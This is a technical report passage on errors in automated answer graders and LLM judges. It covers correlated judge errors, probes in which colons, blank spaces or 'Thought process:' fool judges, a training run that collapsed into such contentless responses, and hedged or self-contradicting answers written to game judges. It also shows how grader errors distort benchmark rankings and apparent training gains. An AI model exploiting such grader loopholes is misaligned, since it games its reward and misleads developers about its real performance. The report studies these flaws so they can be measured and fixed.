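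Having a second grader recheck rejected answers raises J only if it newly accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the incorrect ones. An accurate judge can easily meet this condition after exact match, which rejects many correct answers. *VisualNeedle* combines exact match with a judge in this order. In training, TinyV, a small language model, similarly rechecks answers that a rule-based checker has rejected.

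### Correlated errors in panels of judges

A majority vote among three or more graders can reduce both kinds of error at once. If three independent graders each had an L of 10% and an S of 20%, a majority vote would have an L of 2.8% and an S of 10.4%. The reduction again depends on the graders making different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven developers. The task was not answer grading. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information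 is then

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they used the correct labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

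On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel may still help someone who does not know which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy on the first set was 67.5%, and the majority vote beat that average by 4.5 points. According to Kohli, the earlier paper *Replacing Judges with Juries* compared panels with the average judge, which may explain its more favourable conclusion about them. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), combining three judges that had reference answers also improved agreement with people, to a κ of 0.79.

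The figure of 2.18 does not apply directly to answer grading. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. A reference answer would remove much of that ambiguity, but it could also create new shared errors, because any gaps in the reference list would affect every judge.

Judges of different designs can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing any reasoning. The judges assessed chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their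 errors were independent. For the other model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated a cheaper setup in which an LLM judge decides only the cases where the decision model is uncertain. This setup was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the human labels to choose the cut-off for uncertainty. It mainly saves money, since the decision models cost a small fraction of what the LLM judges did.

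When reference answers are incomplete, new evidence is likely to help more than extra judges. Four plain judges would cost about as much as FactForm, but all four would use the same incomplete list of references. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect but their own annotators found factually correct. With only the references, judges gave these answers average marks between 0.29 and 0.34, so averaging across judges would still leave most of the error. With retrieved facts, the average marks were between 0.65 and 0.78.

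## Probing judges with empty, evasive and manipulated answers

Most of the error rates so far come from models' genuine attempts to answer. A judge that grades these well may still accept an answer that no one trying to answer would give, such as a single colon. Agreement with human labels can't detect this, because ordinary samples contain almost no such answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, collected 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Only 19 consisted of punctuation, random characters, bare claims to be correct or similar text. Wrongly accepting all 19 would lower a judge's agreement by only about 0.01 percentage points.

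A probe can measure lenient errors directly, without anyone labelling answers, by giving the judge a response that is wrong for every question. A colon never answers a mathematics problem, so every acceptance is a lenient error, and the share of problems on which the judge accepts the colon is L for that response. Xin's rewritten reference answers work the same way for strict errors.

In 2024, Thakur and colleagues tested their judges with three empty answers: "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question. The judges usually rejected the repeated question, but some accepted many of the one-word answers. Llama 2 70B was among the worst, although it agreed fairly well with human graders on real answers.

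### Ten responses without content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a much larger test after a training run collapsed into responses of this kind. The ten responses they tested were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Twelve judges graded each response on 18,252 questions from GSM8K, MATH, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and two general collections, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning.

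Every judge had the question and the reference answer. Under their prompt, the general-purpose judges had to reply NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The table compares the results with each judge's κ on 500 ordinary answers, which five people had labelled by majority vote. Zhao and colleagues give no κ for two judges.

| Judge | κ with people, ordinary answers | Average L, contentless responses | Highest L for one response on one dataset |
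|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | – | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.87 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
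| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people almost equally well, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many contentless responses. Acceptance rates also varied widely between responses and datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but on none of the Multi-subject RLVR questions. General-Verifier, a model trained for grading, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems but "Solution" on only 0.1%.

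The general-purpose judges all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their rates do not describe current models. Lyu and colleagues tested two models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems with 14 responses of this kind. Their results show that newer judges can be much more robust and still have one serious flaw. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly everything, but it accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of the problems.

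### Why a judge accepts an empty response

Thakur and colleagues suggest that when a response contains nothing relevant to assess, the judge may assess one of the reference answers instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution. Under both explanations, the judge finds a match without using the response.

Zhao and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from removing the question from the judge's prompt, which leaves the judge no problem to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average L then fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning.

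The differences between the mathematics datasets only partly support the explanation. If judges accept empty responses when they can solve the problem, L should fall as problems get harder. L fell from GSM8K to MATH and again to AIME for Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1, but it rose for Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

Leaving out the question is also an unreliable defence. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' test, but on 86% of the problems in Lyu and colleagues' test. The two tests used different problems and prompts. Zhao and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict and told the judge to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, while Lyu and colleagues let the judge write at length first and told it to reject nonsensical answers. A probe result therefore applies to a judge together with its prompt. Some answers also can't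 be graded fairly without the question.

### Size, reasoning and majority votes

Larger judges do not reliably have a lower L. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest L, but its κ with people was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. L rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

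They also had four judges reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict. The table shows L averaged over the ten responses and five datasets. The Llama figures in the last column are calculated from the results for each dataset.

| Judge | One direct verdict | Reasoning, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
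| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |

Three judges improved, but all four still accepted at least 40% of the contentless responses. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's L rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, perhaps because reasoning gave the judge a chance to solve an easy problem and check the reference against its own solution.

The experiment changed reasoning and voting at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. But voting alone offers little protection, because it reduces L only on questions where the judge usually rejects the response. If a judge accepts a colon on a particular question in 80% of runs, the majority of five independent runs will accept it 94% of the time.

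### Retraining judges to reject empty responses

Zhao and colleagues repaired the fault by adding examples of it to a judge's training data, an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. For 20,000 of the set's questions, they had GPT-4o mini write a new step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence, which usually just introduced the task (for example, finding the mode, median and average of some students' donations). They labelled these sentences incorrect and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined 180,000 examples. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples.

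The resulting judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the contentless responses. They also rejected bare punctuation, even though it is quite unlike the sentences added to their training data. Their agreement with people on ordinary answers stayed high, at κ = 0.90 and 0.87.

The added examples account for only part of the improvement over an untrained judge. Multi-sub RM was also trained from Qwen2.5-7B, but only on the original 160,000 examples. Its L was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, although the two used different prompts. The extra 20,000 examples reduced the average from 1.1% to 0.1% and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%, with almost no change in κ.

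Training a judge can also make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to grade mathematics more accurately. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the trained model's balanced accuracy on ordinary answers was 0.979, up from 0.933 for the original, but it accepted "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, up from 13%.

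Huang and colleagues found that empty or garbled text easily fooled judges that write out their reasoning, whereas xVerify, a trained grader that gives its verdict directly, was far more robust. xVerify's smallest version was also robust in Lyu and colleagues' tests, accepting each of their 14 responses on at most 0.4% of problems. But Llama 3 70B also gave direct verdicts in Zhao and colleagues' main test and had the highest L, so a direct verdict is not enough to make a judge robust, and the training data probably matters more.

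### Verbose, hedged and self-contradicting answers

Manipulated answers can also contain real claims. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answer 3,565 questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond in four ways:

- An ordinary answer had three or four sentences.
- A verbose answer had 10 to 15 sentences.
- For a hedged answer, the prompt told the model to offer several possibilities when unsure and to stay vague enough to fool the judge.
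- For a self-contradicting answer, the model also received the multiple-choice options. It had to name the correct one near the start and a wrong one near the end, and present both as valid.

The judges were GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B, all models from 2024 or 2025. They compared each answer with the reference and gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a mark from 0 to 1. Khatore and colleagues report that ordinary answers scored higher on average than every kind of manipulated answer, except when Gemma-2-2B graded GPQA-Diamond. Gemma-2-2B was a poor judge there, since it accepted every answer in some groups.

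Their detailed results on GPQA-Diamond are less uniform, because hedging slightly raised the average score in 12 of the 32 combinations of judge, answering model, question type and scoring method. Eight of the 12 involved judges other than Gemma-2-2B. Each combination had only about 100 questions, so most of these gains could be due to chance. With yes-or-no verdicts, hedging turned a rejection into an acceptance on at most 9.4% of questions.

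A hedged answer may have scored lower because it was worse, rather than because the judge recognised the hedging. The prompt told the models that they did not need to be accurate, and nobody labelled the hedged answers independently. The self-contradicting answers are a better test. The models could see the options, so many of these answers probably contained the reference. A grader that only searched the text for the reference would have accepted those, but the LLM judges usually gave self-contradicting answers lower scores than ordinary answers.

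These findings are compatible with the high acceptance of responses with no content, partly because the two studies measured different things. Khatore and colleagues tested whether a manipulation scores higher than an honest attempt, while Zhao and colleagues counted every acceptance of a wrong response. Qwen2.5-7B, the only judge in both studies, accepted a colon as correct on about 19% of questions, averaged over the five datasets. A model that always answered with a colon would usually score lower than one that tried to answer, so the colon would be a failed manipulation by Khatore and colleagues' measure.

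The two studies also used different judges and answers. Khatore and colleagues did not test Llama 3 or Qwen2.5-72B, the judges that most often accepted contentless responses. A judge can compare the claims in a hedged or contradictory answer with the reference, but a response consisting only of a colon has no claims to compare. The prompts probably explain less of the difference in results, since both studies included the question and asked for strict grading.

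Thakur and colleagues put admissions of ignorance, such as "I'm sorry but I do not know the answer to that question", in a category of miscellaneous wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 80% of the answers in that category as correct, and Llama 3 70B accepted 60%. The category made up only 1.2% of the sample, so these percentages come from a handful of answers.

### Answers that match the reference

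The opposite probe uses a response that must be correct, such as the reference answer repeated word for word. Many of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested sometimes marked such responses wrong, although a simple string comparison would always accept them.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) made the probe harder by replacing the reference with a false one. It tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the false reference and one that gave the original, true answer. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100%, one that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that graded by the facts instead would score 0%. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random name or term of the same type.

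| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the loss came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5, the newest judge, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Larger models were not consistently better, and prompts with examples or more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the false reference, the loss almost disappeared on the one dataset where they report this test. The judges could therefore follow the instructions when the reference agreed with their own answers.

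These rejections are correct when judged by the facts. The probe matters most when a reference is newer than the judge's knowledge, because the judge may then also reject a true answer.

A judge that compares the reference with its own knowledge could fail both kinds of probe. It would accept a lone colon as an answer when the reference fit that knowledge, and reject an answer that matched the reference when the reference contradicted that knowledge.

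### Testing graders before training

Developers can run such probes before they use a grader in training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, automates them with fuzzing, which tests software with many deliberately altered inputs. Ray's program alters answers to simple tasks in known ways, for example by adding a contradictory final answer or writing a fraction as a percentage. It then runs a permissive and a stricter version of the grader on the same cases. Answers that only the permissive version accepts show developers where to look for lenient errors.

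Ray tested rule-based checkers, most of which had deliberate bugs. One mathematics checker accepted the first matching number anywhere in a response and passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a check for contradictions made no difference, but with a tighter numerical tolerance the checker rejected the remaining 28.

The same method can test existing software. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of 60 wrong ones. Those ten responses contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, while Math-Verify could read 90.

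A grader can pass a test for lenient errors by rejecting everything. In another of Ray's tests, a program that checks structured commands rejected all 80 invalid examples, but only because it could not read any of them. Developers therefore need to include answers that the grader should accept, such as the references, and count unreadable responses separately, as Xin did.

Even a grader that passes both kinds of probe may fail on other inputs. If a judge rejects a response on all 471 problems in a random sample, its true L for that response could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The result is also weak evidence about similar responses. Lyu and colleagues found that L for one response could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for others of its type. Researchers continue to find new triggers, even for judges that reject the familiar ones.

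A fixed set of probes also can't adapt as a model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi warn that such tests may therefore understate a grader's lenient errors, although they found no study that had measured this directly in reinforcement learning. A grader that fails a probe won't necessarily cause training to go wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted many contentless responses in Huang and colleagues' probes, but the policy they trained with it did not learn to exploit this weakness.

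## How grader errors change benchmark scores, rankings and capability claims

A benchmark score counts wrong answers the grader accepted and leaves out correct answers it rejected. The resulting error depends on L, S and the model's true accuracy, so the same grader can overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong model's.

### Reported and true accuracy

If a model's true accuracy is A, the grader accepts a share 1 − S of its correct answers and a share L of the rest. Reported accuracy is therefore

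R = (1 − S)A + L(1 − A) = L + J·A

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this formula for LLM judges, and Gupta and Joshi give the equivalent for rewards in training. Subtracting A from both sides gives the bias in the score:

R − A = L(1 − A) − S·A

The first term is the wrong answers the grader accepts, and the second is the correct answers it rejects. They cancel when the model's accuracy A equals L/(L + S). The score is too high for models below that accuracy and too low for models above it.

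Two of the graders that Feng and colleagues tested on EVOUNA show how large the bias can be. Their yes-or-no LLM judge had an L of 2.7% and an S of 19.8%, while BEM, the older equivalence model, had an L of 39.5% and an S of 15.3%.

| True accuracy | Reported by the LLM judge | Reported by BEM |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 40% |
| 20% | 18% | 49% |
| 50% | 41% | 62% |
| 90% | 72% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 85% |

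The judge gives a model that is right 90% of the time a score of about 72%, almost entirely because it rejects correct answers. BEM gives a model that is right 20% of the time about 49%, because most of that model's answers are wrong and BEM accepts many of them. The judge's score is accurate for a model that is right 12% of the time, and BEM's for one that is right 72% of the time.

The bottom row gives the highest score that each grader can award. Successive models might level off at about 80% under the LLM judge because it cannot award more, and readers could mistake this plateau for a limit on what the models know.

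The same calculation applies to the two human-checked graders described at the start of this report. The fire-safety judge understates the accuracy of any model that is right more than about 18% of the time. The image-question grader, which makes almost no strict errors, overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than about 94% of the time. Both figures assume that L and S are the same for every model, which is doubtful because Math-Verify's S and several judges' L were higher on answers from stronger models.

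### Smaller gaps and reversed rankings

If L and S are the same for two models, L cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

R₁ − R₂ = J(A₁ − A₂)

The better model still scores higher as long as J is positive, but its lead shrinks. A true lead of 4 points becomes 3.1 points under the LLM judge and 1.8 under BEM. A smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark graded by BEM would need roughly five times as many questions as one with a perfect grader to detect the same true lead.

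A grader can rank a worse model above a better one if its error rates differ between them. This could happen if the grader has a lenient error rate (L) of 3% for both models but rejects more of the better model's correct answers, perhaps because that model writes longer ones.

| | True accuracy | L | S | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 3% | 15% | 68.6% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 3% | 5% | 72.0% |

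Model 1's five-point lead becomes a 3.4-point deficit. With the other numbers unchanged, the ranking reverses once Model 1's S exceeds 10.75%, so a difference of about six points in S is enough to hide a five-point lead.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the answers. The questions are multiple choice, so the true accuracies are known.

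| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Score from Mistral Large | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Mistral Large's L | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Mistral Large's S | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Score from Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B's L | 56.5% | 44.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B's S | 25.4% | 2.5% |

Gemma 3's true lead of 4.8 points became a deficit of 12.7 points under one judge and 11.5 under the other. The 95% confidence intervals for both deficits exclude zero, so the usual significance test would have supported the wrong ranking. The main cause was the difference in S, as both judges rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Both judges also accepted a larger share of Gemma 3's wrong answers, but Gemma 3 had too few wrong answers for this to offset the loss. A preference for related models can't explain the result, because Gemma 4 also ranked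 Gemma 3 second.

These judges had a harder task than most answer graders. They had no reference answer and were asked to judge whether each model's reasoning, shown without the final letter, was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A model can choose the right letter after weak reasoning, so some of the strict errors may have been fair verdicts on the reasoning. The error rates are therefore much higher than one would expect from a good judge with a reference, but the arithmetic is the same for any grader whose S differs between models.

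A judge can get the gap between two models right while getting both scores wrong. With Mistral Large as the judge, the two models scored 72.3% and 69.8% on MMLU-Pro's law questions, but their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The 2.5-point gap was almost exactly right only because the judge happened to overstate both scores by about 39 points. On the engineering questions, its errors were unequal and inflated a true lead of 1.2 points to 9.3.

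### How many accepted answers are wrong

A headline such as "a model has solved its first problems on this test" depends on particular accepted answers being correct, and L alone does not give the chance that they are. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

L(1 − A) / R

Suppose a model answers 5% of 2,000 hard questions correctly, and the grader accepts 3% of wrong answers (L) and rejects 5% of correct ones (S). The grader accepts 95 of the 100 correct answers and 57 of the 1,900 wrong ones. The model therefore scores 7.6%, and about 38% of its 152 accepted answers are wrong. If its true accuracy were 1%, about 76% of its accepted answers would be wrong.

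If L is 3%, a model that can't solve any of the questions on a 100-question test will still be marked correct on three of them on average, and it has a 95% chance of being marked correct on at least one. A first success on a very hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence until someone has read the answer. Reading the accepted answers takes little time because there are so few.

On a nearly solved benchmark, strict errors distort scores more than lenient ones do. If the same grader marks a model that is right 95% of the time, the model scores 90.4%. About half of the answers the grader rejects are correct, so the rejections are an unreliable list of the model's remaining weaknesses. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%.

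### Resampling until the grader accepts

Developers also use graders to select answers, by having the model try a question repeatedly and returning the first answer the grader accepts. A system that already had a reference answer would not need the model, so these graders normally work without one, and their L can be high as a result.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that the accuracy of the returned answer is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

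(1 − S)A / R

The average number of attempts is 1/R. The table applies both formulas to a question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time.

| L | S | Accuracy of the returned answer | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 62.5% | 13 |
| 3% | 50% | 46.7% | 19 |
| 1.5% | 5% | 76.9% | 16 |
| 0% | 50% | 100% | 40 |

If a grader makes no lenient errors, the process eventually returns a correct answer, even if the grader rejects half of the correct answers it sees. Its strict errors only make the process take longer. But if the lenient error rate L is 3%, more attempts cannot raise the accuracy above 62.5%, because the process stops at the first accepted answer, even if it is wrong.

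The analysis applies to one question at a time, so L is the share of wrong answers to that question that the grader accepts. A grader with a low average L can still have a very high L on a question where the model's most common mistake looks right.

Testing a system with only a few attempts can hide how much a grader's lenient errors would lower its success rate with many attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that generates N answers and picks one at random from those the grader accepts, and shows that lenient errors reduce the system's success rate by at most N × L. With the grader in the table's first row, the system succeeds 20.4% of the time with five attempts, compared with 21.6% if the grader had the same S but made no lenient errors. With 100 attempts, the figures are 62.5% and 99.2%.

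Many graders return a score, which lets a developer demand a higher one before accepting. Raising the threshold lowers L but increases S. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with L on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers accepted, 1 − S, on the vertical. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy after very many attempts depends on the curve's slope where it leaves the origin, meaning the ratio of (1 − S) to L when the grader accepts almost nothing. If that slope is m, accuracy approaches

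mA / (mA + 1 − A)

If A is 5% for a question, the limit is 51% with a slope of 20 and 84% with a slope of 100. The limit is 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, or if the slope is infinite.

Accuracy after a few attempts depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the grader accepts almost everything. The two ends can have different shapes, so later results can't be predicted from early ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even under a common assumption about the curve's shape, the same early gains can lead to no further improvement or to eventual perfect accuracy. On one GSM8K question, they found that answers from Qwen3-1.7B improved at about the same rate under different graders at first, but the results later diverged. Generating a fixed number of answers and returning the one with the highest score approaches the same accuracy as the number of attempts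 grows, but it needs more attempts on average to reach a given accuracy.

If wrong answers do harm, extra attempts can make a system worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled this with error rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was three or fewer. The first attempts tend to solve the easier problems, leaving mostly ones the model can't solve, so an answer the grader accepts on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong.

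### Scores that changed with the grading program

Developers have seen distortions this large in published and internal scores, often from the step that extracts the final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, found that models often ignored the required answer format on MATH, even with worked examples in the prompt. Searching for the answer in three formats instead of one sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points.

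The gap can be much larger. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B once on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, saved the responses, and scored them with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, and searching for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. The low score may be because an equals sign in a worked solution often comes before an intermediate result. A permissive search can therefore cause strict errors by extracting the wrong number.

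A low score can look like the result of grader errors but have another cause, such as a limit on response length. In another of Verma's tests, the same model scored 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At the lower limit, 59.2% of the responses stopped before they were finished, and a better grader can't recover any answers missing from them.

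Extraction can also inflate scores. The public leaderboard for OpenTWBench, a set of questions about Taiwan, used to accept a boxed option letter if there was one. Otherwise, the program searched for a letter at the start of the response and then anywhere in the text, so a model that ignored the required format could get credit for a letter it had only mentioned. The maintainers removed this fallback search in October 2026. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports that 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 of them by more than ten points, with a median fall of 2.4 points.

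The old rule was strict with models that followed the format and lenient with the others, so L and S differed between models, which could change their ranking. The new rule counts any response without a readable box as wrong, so some of the points that the maintainers removed may have been for correct answers. The leaderboard now shows each score with the share of responses that the program could read, so readers can judge how much of a low score could come from format.

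A larger change in ranking occurred on GSM8K. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, rose from third-to-last to second place after the benchmark's flawed questions were revised. The flaws included ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys as well as grading faults, so the share of the change caused by the grader is unknown.

### Apparent gains from training

Training can reduce S without making a model's answers more accurate. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time before and after training, and L is zero. If it learns to write its answers where the grader looks for them, and S falls from 40% to 10%, its score rises from 42% to 63%.

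In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argued that faults of this kind had inflated the results of several widely read papers on reinforcement learning, some of which reported gains even from random rewards. They compared the accuracies that seven papers reported for their models before reinforcement learning with official figures or standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers' figures were lower, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model did when evaluated correctly. The likely causes they named included answer format and parsing, sampling settings, limits on response length and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

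One paper reported that training on correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 28.8 points, from about 49%. A standardised evaluation put the starting score at 64.3%, which reduces the gain to about 14 points.

This comparison takes the starting score from one evaluation and the final score from another. If the standardised evaluation had also scored the trained model 15 points higher, the gain would have been as large as the paper reported. The essay therefore gives good reason to doubt the size of the gains but doesn't establish their true size. Measuring it requires grading both models' responses in the same way, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual responses so that others can do this.

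In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) did this for released models. He generated responses from each model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and scored them with extraction programs copied from public code. He then scored the same responses with his own program, which accepts a clearly stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge.

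| Where the program looks for the answer | Change in accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| The last box only | +30.6 points |
| A box or a clearly stated answer (Lyu's program) | +9.8 points |
| A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The responses are identical in every row. The original model usually stated its answer in a sentence, while the trained model usually put it in a box, so a program that reads only boxes made far more strict errors on the original model. Lyu's figure of 9.8 points is probably still too high, because the third program found correct answers from the original model that Lyu's program had missed.

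The public programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, while Lyu's program measured 4.0. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in format. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses without the answer key, the estimate was 77%. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the share only from 82% to 79%, because the original models often ignored the request.

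The result does not hold for every model. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, the share was about 2%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The original model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. On free-form mathematics, 96% to 97% of readable responses contained a box before and after training. The programs that read only boxes therefore showed almost the same gain as Lyu's.

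The 82% shows that a grader can produce most of an apparent gain when training changes where a model writes its answers. It does not estimate how much any published result was inflated, because Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to benchmarks that their developers had not used them for. At least 13 of the 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results that Lyu found in recent releases came from programs that extract the answer from the text, so the same fault could have affected them.

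### Choosing a confidence rule with wrong labels

Grader errors can also affect which answers a system withholds. A system may estimate how likely each of its answers is to be correct and withhold those below a threshold. These estimates are often too high or too low, so developers adjust them with a rule fitted to graded answers. Feng and colleagues studied how wrong grades affect this adjustment.

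They compared four kinds of rule. One keeps the model's raw confidence, and one gives every answer the same confidence. The other two adjust the raw confidence, Platt scaling by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve and isotonic regression by fitting a series of rising steps. Developers commonly choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

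Let p be the confidence that rule a gives an answer, and q the confidence that rule b gives it. If the grader's label is s, the difference between the two rules' Brier scores on this answer is

(p − s)² − (q − s)² = p² − q² − 2s(p − q)

With the true label Y in place of s, only the last term changes. Subtracting one version from the other and averaging over all the answers gives the amount by which the grader distorts the comparison:

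D(grader) − D(truth) = −2 × average of (p − q)(s − Y)

Here D is rule a's Brier score minus rule b's, so a negative value favours rule a. The identity is exact. A grading error doesn't change D if both rules give the answer the same confidence. If their confidences differ, a strict error favours the rule with lower confidence, and a lenient error favours the rule with higher confidence.

In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, exact match rejected a correct answer because it was worded differently from the reference. The model's raw confidence in the answer was 1.00, which was perfect by the true label, while isotonic regression gave it a confidence of 0.72. The grading error shifts the comparison on this answer by −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1), or −0.56, in favour of isotonic regression.

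The main test used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B answered them and stated their confidence. Feng and colleagues used exact match to fit the rules and choose among them, separately for each model and benchmark. They then had people label the answers to 90 questions they had set aside, of which 115 answers were judged correct and 26 incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the incorrect ones, giving a measured accuracy of 48% when the true accuracy was 82%. Rules fitted to such labels therefore underestimate how often answers are correct.

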